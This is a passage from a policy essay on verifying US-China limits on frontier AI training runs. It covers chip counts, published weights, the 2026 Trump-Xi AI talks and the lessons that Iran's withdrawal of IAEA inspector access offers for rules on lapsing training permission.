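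Even if China's leaders were willing, they would need their agencies to agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries and other bodies with a stake in AI policy, including the Ministry of State Security and the army, as well as newer technical networks. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Ministry of State Security, whose work includes catching spies, would probably resist foreign inspectors as firmly as the CIA and the FBI did in 1987.

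### Published weights and secret training runs

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. An inspector who copied a published model would not be stealing a secret. Inspectors could also compare hashes to check that a data center was serving a published model, without learning anything new about the model.

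Published weights do not show how much training produced them, however. Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each word fragment × number of word fragments

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion weights for each fragment of text and had trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft. Anyone with the weights can confirm the 37 billion, but the 14.8 trillion comes from the company's report. If DeepSeek had used only 4 trillion fragments, the file of weights would have been the same size, but the run would have needed about 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations and stayed under the limit.

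DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips would have averaged about a third of full speed during the reported run, which makes the company's account plausible. But the figures don't show what the chips did the rest of the time, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its cost figures excluded earlier research and experiments. A company could also publish one model and keep a stronger one for itself or the army, so inspectors would still need meters and logs.

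### Who is easier to watch from outside?

American AI companies reveal a lot without meaning to. Journalists have reported on their security reviews, employees resign in public, courts make companies produce documents, and investors demand figures. Chinese companies face some of these pressures too, since Alibaba, Tencent and others sell shares to foreigners. But China's press and courts are much less free to expose a project that the government wants to hide. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) finds that outsiders often wildly misunderstand each country's approach to regulating AI.

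This openness comes mostly from American companies and much less from the American government. Chinese analysts can read a great deal about Anthropic but almost nothing about the National Security Agency's clusters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing group, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. According to the Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told the center in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies set up a new testing process, which will use classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

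China's government may know more about its companies than the US government does about American ones. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that China has built over four years, while American developers still submit models for government testing voluntarily. China could therefore hand over more records at the start of an agreement, though the US would have to decide how far to trust them.

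Satellites help somewhat, but the estimate that outsiders could find a site with 10,000 H100s rests on a single open analysis, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges. Nobody has established how small a site would have to be to escape notice. The paper also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do.

### Fewer chips, and some that should not be there

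Sheehan writes that China has far less computing power than the United States because of American export controls. If inspectors counted China's chips, Washington would learn the exact size of the gap. A low number would weaken China's bargaining position. Khrushchev similarly feared that inspectors would expose Soviet weakness. If the number were high, Washington might conclude that its controls were failing and tighten them.

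The count would also show how well China makes its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending the controls, so his remark is weak evidence about Chinese chips. But it does show that American officials are still guessing about China's chipmaking ability, which an inspection would let them measure.

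Smuggled chips are a more specific reason to refuse. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If inspectors recorded serial numbers, Nvidia could match them to its sales records, and American prosecutors could trace the dealers who had illegally supplied Chinese companies.

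An amnesty for chips bought before the agreement could remove much of this danger, if Congress accepted it. Inspectors could instead attach their own tags and ignore the maker's serial numbers. But then they couldn't check the chips against sales records, which is one of the few ways to notice that a batch has gone to an undeclared site.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year and could also use them to help monitor an international agreement. Using the same checks for both purposes is efficient for the United States, but it is a problem for China because a device that proves compliance with a treaty could also help enforce export controls. China is already suspicious of such features.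 In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors.

Inspectors who read training data might also embarrass Chinese companies by finding evidence of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American officials and companies accuse Chinese companies of doing this, and a data set containing millions of answers from Claude or ChatGPT would prove it. Beijing could avoid this risk by accepting meters and hashes but not open-ended searches of training data.

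China and the United States both have good reasons to refuse intrusive inspections, and it is hard to say which would lose more. Inspections in China would reveal facts that could bring sanctions and tighter controls. American companies have a simpler worry, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. Inspectors would see methods that could help competitors catch up, which could shrink the US lead.

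### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing summit in May, the two countries agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The Asia Society points out that Beijing announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. An earlier round of government talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed.

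On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposal as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not up for negotiation, although Beijing wanted to discuss them. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

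Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

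The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, lasted about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. This may be part of the "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported, but no published text shows whether it is. On the same day, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

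No public account of the three meetings mentions inspecting data centers or verifying limits on training. Officials may have raised these measures privately, but the public agenda suggests several steps would have to come first. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The exchange on testing methods is the most natural place to start, since both sides have already agreed to discuss them.

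### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Beijing's first response to calls for a slowdown was hostile. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation. China's commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony" (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told the Global Times that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

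Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, caution against reading this as a rejection of any slowdown. Official criticism focused mostly on how Amodei described China and relatively little on pacing. Many Chinese specialists doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan would not work. But in private conversations with Sheehan and Zhuang, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang do not identify these people as decision-makers, so their remarks show little more than that the subject is open to discussion.

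Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes one of the clearest Chinese arguments for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong objects to the idea that rivals must build trust before they cooperate, citing the satellites, seismic stations and on-site inspections of the Cold War. Dong wants checks on AI to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and to protect model weights and trade secrets. Dong thinks Beijing cannot separate safety tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make those models, and that Washington gets little reassurance from promises it cannot check.

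Dong writes mainly about testing models and keeping tamper-evident records of what they do, and never proposes letting Americans into Chinese data centers. But a jointly designed test would answer Beijing's complaint that American institutions write the rules. If China helped build the equipment, it would also have less reason to fear hidden functions in it.

The joint paper that Shih, Song and colleagues published through the Safe AI Forum on November 24 covers the practical questions in more detail. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two Chinese scholars of international relations, and Western researchers such as Jeffrey Ding and Christoph Winter. Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Plausible examples would be an outside audit,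 a cryptographic proof and a meter on a power cable.

They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They say their mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Experts from the two countries have therefore agreed on a research program but not on an inspection system. They wrote in a personal capacity and could not commit either government.

### What each side might accept first

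The two countries would find different forms of access difficult:

| Form of access | For China | For the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Easy for published models, harder for secret ones | Companies already admit testers they choose, but not Chinese officials |
| Counting chips | Could expose shortages and smuggled chips | Fairly easy at commercial sites |
| Cameras and power meters | Acceptable if China helps design them | Acceptable if they cannot transmit secretly |
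| Re-running logged jobs | Easier where the weights are public | Hard, because the weights are secret |
| Reading code and data | Could expose distillation and break secrecy laws | Could expose the methods behind its lead |

If each government offered only what it found easy, China would offer tests of its published models and the United States would offer a count of its chips. Neither side would learn much from the other's offer. A useful first step would require similarly difficult concessions from both.

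The easiest first step would be a joint trial, modeled on the nuclear measurements of 1988, on a cluster that does no secret work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, could take part without opening any working data center. Washington would have to license any American technology the Chinese engineers saw.

Each country might next allow cameras and power meters at a few declared commercial sites, and report each site's total computing power instead of its chips' serial numbers. War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could also require data centers to produce usage logs. China and American cloud companies would probably accept sharing summaries of these logs before the full records. Both countries would leave military clusters, code and interviews until last, if they allowed them at all.

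Beijing would probably want something in return for going first, most obviously looser chip controls, but Greer kept those out of the September talks. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China treats safety merely as a way to get more chips, because a government that makes half-hearted concessions will not do the work properly. That worry is reasonable for safety research, where outsiders cannot easily observe effort. It applies less to inspection, because a government either admits inspectors or does not. China might reasonably ask why it should reveal its chip shortage to the country that caused it without getting any relief.

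### Should unequal openness mean unequal inspection?

Inspectors would need to uncover more in China than in the United States, because outsiders can learn less about China in other ways. Suppose journalists, satellites and spies would have a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret training run in the United States but only a 20 percent chance in China. If both governments want an 80 percent chance of exposing any secret run, inspectors would have to catch 60 percent of the runs those sources missed in the United States and 75 percent in China. These figures are invented, but any similar gap would justify more inspection of China.

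Beijing would reject a treaty that singled China out. It already calls American safety proposals a form of containment, and such a treaty would support that claim. The two countries could instead accept identical rules that lead to different numbers of visits. The INF Treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights but covered about four times as many Soviet sites as American ones.

For AI, a rule based on the number of declared chips would send more inspectors to the United States than to China. If each country received one routine visit a year for every 100,000 chips, a country with five million chips would get 50 visits and one with 500,000 would get five. That would help Beijing present the agreement as fair, but American companies would complain. Washington would need something to make up for China's secrecy, such as an equal quota of surprise visits for each side. China can already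 see more of the United States from outside than the United States can see of China, so the quota would probably benefit Washington more. For that reason, and given its record on test-ban inspections, China would probably fight hardest over the surprise visits.

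## What happens when a state withdraws access it has granted?

A state can shut out inspectors it has admitted, and Iran has done so several times. Until 2025 it mostly cut access a piece at a time, so inspectors lost one kind of evidence while keeping another. They can never recover some of the lost evidence.

### How Iran cut access in steps

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) far more access than its ordinary inspections, which track nuclear material such as uranium. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which let inspectors visit places Iran had not declared.

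President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. Exactly a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one, and on February 23, 2021, it stopped carrying out the rest, including the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants because a separate, older agreement covered them.

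The agency and Iran then made a temporary arrangement for the extra equipment. Cameras and meters kept recording and inspectors serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seals. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct what it had missed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes how this began to fail in June 2021, when an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran let the agency install new cameras that December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing since the incident.

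On June 8, 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium particles found at undeclared sites. Thirty members voted for the resolution and only Russia and China voted against it, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. The same day, Iran announced that it would remove the 27 cameras and other equipment that monitored compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 cameras under an older agreement were unaffected. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks, but Iran did not do so.

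In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, as its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allowed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agency still had 122 approved inspectors two years later, so the main loss was expertise.

### Why inspectors cannot fill the gap later

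Inspectors have continuity of knowledge when unbroken records account for everything that has happened since their last count. They can then calculate what should be there:

expected stock = last count + production − items used or removed

If the records stop, returning inspectors can count what they find, but not what a workshop made in the meantime and sent elsewhere. Suppose they last counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors at a workshop that can make 50 a month. They return after a year without cameras and find 1,200. The state declares that it made 200, which matches the count. But it could have made 600 and hidden 400, and a recount at the workshop would not rule that out. Purchase records and interviews might narrow the range, though the state controls most of that evidence.

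The 2025 report states that the agency will not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made, but describes the gap in the agency's knowledge of the uranium as a problem that Iran must urgently address. The difference is probably because the agency had a good figure for the uranium just before it lost access in June 2025. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. If inspectors found and measured all of it, they would know that none of that stock had gone missing, although Iran might have enriched more since. They have no comparable figure for centrifuges after February 2021.

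A data center would pose both problems. Inspectors who returned after a gap could recount the chips and compare the serial numbers with their baseline, but they could not find out what the chips had been doing. In 30 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, or 26 times the limit in the MIRI draft. A gap of three or four weeks, which the IAEA thought it might be able to bridge in Iran, would therefore be long enough for a large training run.

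Iran's temporary arrangement could work somewhat better for AI. A data center could keep its own logs during a dispute and send inspectors only the hashes, which would let them detect any later edits. But a hash cannot recover a log that has been erased or lost in a fire. The owner could reduce that risk by storing an encrypted copy in a neutral country, though the owner could still refuse to hand over the key.

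### The break after the 2025 strikes

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear inspection obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. They had already left when Iran enacted a law on July 2 suspending cooperation with the agency.

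In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Grossi said it covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief says agreement provides for access* (2025). Araghchi said inspectors currently had no access and that Iran would negotiate the type of access later (Dawn, 2025). Iran declared the agreement void on November 20, the day the board adopted another resolution against it.

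Iran let inspectors back into sites that had not been bombed. By late February 2026 they had visited each of these at least once, except a power plant in early construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. When they resumed in June, inspectors could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

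A memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed on June 17 offered another chance to restore inspectors' access. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the United States would lift sanctions under a final deal (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this supervision obviously required inspections. A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had said that inspectors were not scheduled to visit the bombed sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). Fighting soon resumed, and the memorandum expired in August without the peace talks it had called for (MercoPress, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*, 2026).

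In September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The agency's statute requires this step after a finding like the one the board had made 454 days earlier, in June 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany attributed the delay to patience (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

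Iran told the UN nuclear agency in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and insisted that the agency keep what it knew confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iranian officials had previously accused the agency of passing information to Israel. The Associated Press mentions no specific leak in Iran's latest letter, but the fear is understandable because UN inspections in Iraq were used for spying.

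Inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites when the IAEA's board met on November 19 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### What Iran gained and lost

Cutting access in steps gave Iran something to bargain with at each stage. It could offer to restore the cameras or approve the inspectors again, and no single cut was serious enough to make other governments give up on the access that remained. The cuts also hid how many centrifuges Iran was making, though inspectors kept measuring its growing stock of enriched uranium until June 2025. Since then, uncertainty about where the uranium is may have become Iran's most useful bargaining tool. According to Grossi, the stock would be enough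 for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

By reducing inspectors' access, Iran lost the ability to show convincingly that it has no secret centrifuges, even if it has none. The Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force in September 2025, though Iran rejects their validity. It is less clear whether reduced access led to the bombing. Inspectors had visited the enrichment plant at Fordow on June 10 and one at Natanz on June 11, so the access Iran still allowed did not protect it. Another government could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors offers little protection from attack.

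Iran says it was reacting to what others did. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as arguing that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reverses cause and effect. The timing partly supports this. Iran's first cuts came a year to the day after the American withdrawal, and it announced the removal of the cameras and the end of the Cairo agreement on days when the board voted against it. But a government using access as a bargaining tool would have acted at the same moments.

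Iran's behavior after the strikes is just as hard to interpret. It admitted inspectors to sites where there was little to bomb, but not to those where it might be keeping highly enriched uranium. A government that was hiding material would do this, but so would one that feared another attack, because an inspector's report could tell the attacker where to aim. Iran may have both motives. The fear is more credible because the attack of February 2026 came two weeks after inspectors had visited two more sites. On the other hand, the uranium particles at undeclared sites were a problem long before the strikes, and Iran has still not let the agency examine the Isfahan plant's design, though the agency offered to do so at an office in Tehran.

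### North Korea and New START

North Korea cut off access all at once. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium facilities and received fuel oil, among other benefits. In late 2002, the United States accused it of running a secret uranium program and halted the oil. North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second weapon the next month. Other governments had clear warning from the expulsions, but none managed to use it to stop the program.

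Russia's withdrawal from inspections was less dangerous. Moscow and Washington had paused visits under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, during the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to reach American bases. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. Washington responded by withholding its own data. The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, though not the warheads inside each missile. Both countries had so many weapons that a small violation would hardly have changed the balance between them.

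Iran and North Korea both withdrew access after losing much of what they had received in exchange. An AI agreement would be more likely to last if inspections and permission to train always came together, because a state that admitted inspectors but could not train would soon have little reason to keep admitting them.

### A 90-day run and a 60-day dispute

Suppose a state that has resumed frontier training starts a 90-day run and shuts inspectors out the same day. The other parties complain, and the agreement gives its ruling body 60 days to decide. If permission continues in the meantime, the state can finish:

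60 ÷ 90 = two-thirds of the run before any ruling

If the full run needed 10²⁶ operations, the state would have completed about 6.7 × 10²⁵. It would also have saved copies of the partly trained model, which it could keep even if it obeyed an order to stop. Those copies may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

A state that planned to cheat could do better by waiting. If it shut inspectors out on day 30 of the 90-day run, the run would finish on the day of the ruling. If it waited until day 45, the run would finish 15 days before the ruling. Once the inspectors were gone, the state could also move chips from serving users to training. With twice as many chips and no loss of efficiency, it could complete a 90-day run in 45 days.

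Sixty days is also optimistic. The IAEA's board took 454 days to report Iran to the Security Council, long enough for a state to complete five consecutive 90-day training runs.

Alternatively, permission to train could lapse automatically when inspectors lose access. Suppose the state has three days to let them back in, and must save its work and pause if it doesn't. By the time it pauses, it would have completed about 3 percent of the run instead of 67 percent.

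| | Permission continues until a violation is found | Permission lapses after three days without access |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful training by day 60 | Two-thirds of the run | About 3 percent |
| What the others must prove | That the state trained something forbidden | That inspectors cannot get in |
| Who benefits from a slow ruling | The state that shut inspectors out | Its rivals |
| Harm if the state is innocent | None | Up to 57 days of delay |

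Proving a violation is hardest when inspectors are absent, because the evidence is inside the building. Automatic lapse avoids this problem by making any training after the third day a violation, whatever the cluster is training. Rivals would still have to find out whether training had stopped. Training and serving users look alike from outside, so the owner would probably have to switch off most of the cluster to show that training had stopped. Rivals could then use satellites to check for heat from the cooling equipment.

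The rule cannot physically stop a state determined to break out, which could ignore the lapse of its permission as easily as a ruling. But its rivals would know on day 3 that it was training without permission. They would then have 87 days to respond before the run ended, compared with 30 if they had to wait for the ruling.

Automatic lapse would also need to cover cuts in access like Iran's, which came in small steps. A state might first cancel interviews, then delay access to the logs, then switch off a few meters, and argue each time that the cut was too minor to justify stopping a run. The agreement could list in advance the consequence of each cut. Losing the meters or the logs might suspend the current run, because inspectors would no longer know what the chips were doing, while losing interviews might only block approval of the next run.

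### Could a rival manufacture a dispute?

Automatic lapse gives inspectors, and the governments behind them, a way to stop a rival's training. They could demand to see something the agreement does not cover, wait for a refusal and report that they had lost access. If the targeted state was six months ahead, a 60-day stoppage would erase about a third of its lead, and three such stoppages would erase all of it.

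The damage would be mostly lost time, because engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy. If the run used 25,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 60 days would cost $72 million. That is a modest sum for a frontier developer, but a government that expected AI to decide its security might care far more about the two-month delay.

Still, letting a run continue could be much worse. Suppose a forbidden run that gets two-thirds of the way does ten times as much harm as a 60-day delay imposed on an innocent state. Letting permission lapse automatically then does less harm on average unless more than ten in every 11 interruptions are innocent. The tenfold figure is invented, and the rule would change how often each kind of interruption happened, because automatic lapse would encourage false disputes and continuing permission would encourage states to shut inspectors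 out.

The parties could discourage false disputes by basing any suspension of training permission on an observable event rather than an inspector's suspicion. Examples include a refused visit to a room on an agreed list or a meter that stops reporting for a day. Inspectors from a country with no frontier developer could confirm the event. If the state offered another way to answer the inspectors' question, as managed access allows, a small panel could restore permission within five days while the full dispute continued.

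Another option is to make rivals stop training too when one state's permission lapses, until the panel rules, so that nobody could catch up by starting a false dispute. But a leading state that was content with a halt could then stop everyone by refusing inspectors, so the parties would need to limit how long the pause could last.

Under a strict rule, a state could lose its permission to train because a rival had attacked it or threatened to. Iran had cut access several times by June 2025, but the remaining inspections stopped that month because Israel was bombing the sites, and Iran suspended cooperation only afterwards. An exception for attacks would help, but a state could then exaggerate a threat to keep inspectors away. Meters that keep transmitting when inspectors can't travel would solve part of the problem, since permission could depend on their readings for a few weeks. They would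 also help in a pandemic like the one that interrupted New START inspections.

Automatic lapse of permission to train would make governments more cautious about signing. China distrusts inspections based on other countries' intelligence, and would probably insist that a foreign accusation could never stop a run by itself. The three-day limit would be a problem for the United States. If a company refused entry and a federal judge took four days to issue a warrant, an American run would lose its permission even though the government was trying to comply. The limit would have to be long enough for an American court to act, and China would get the same number of days.
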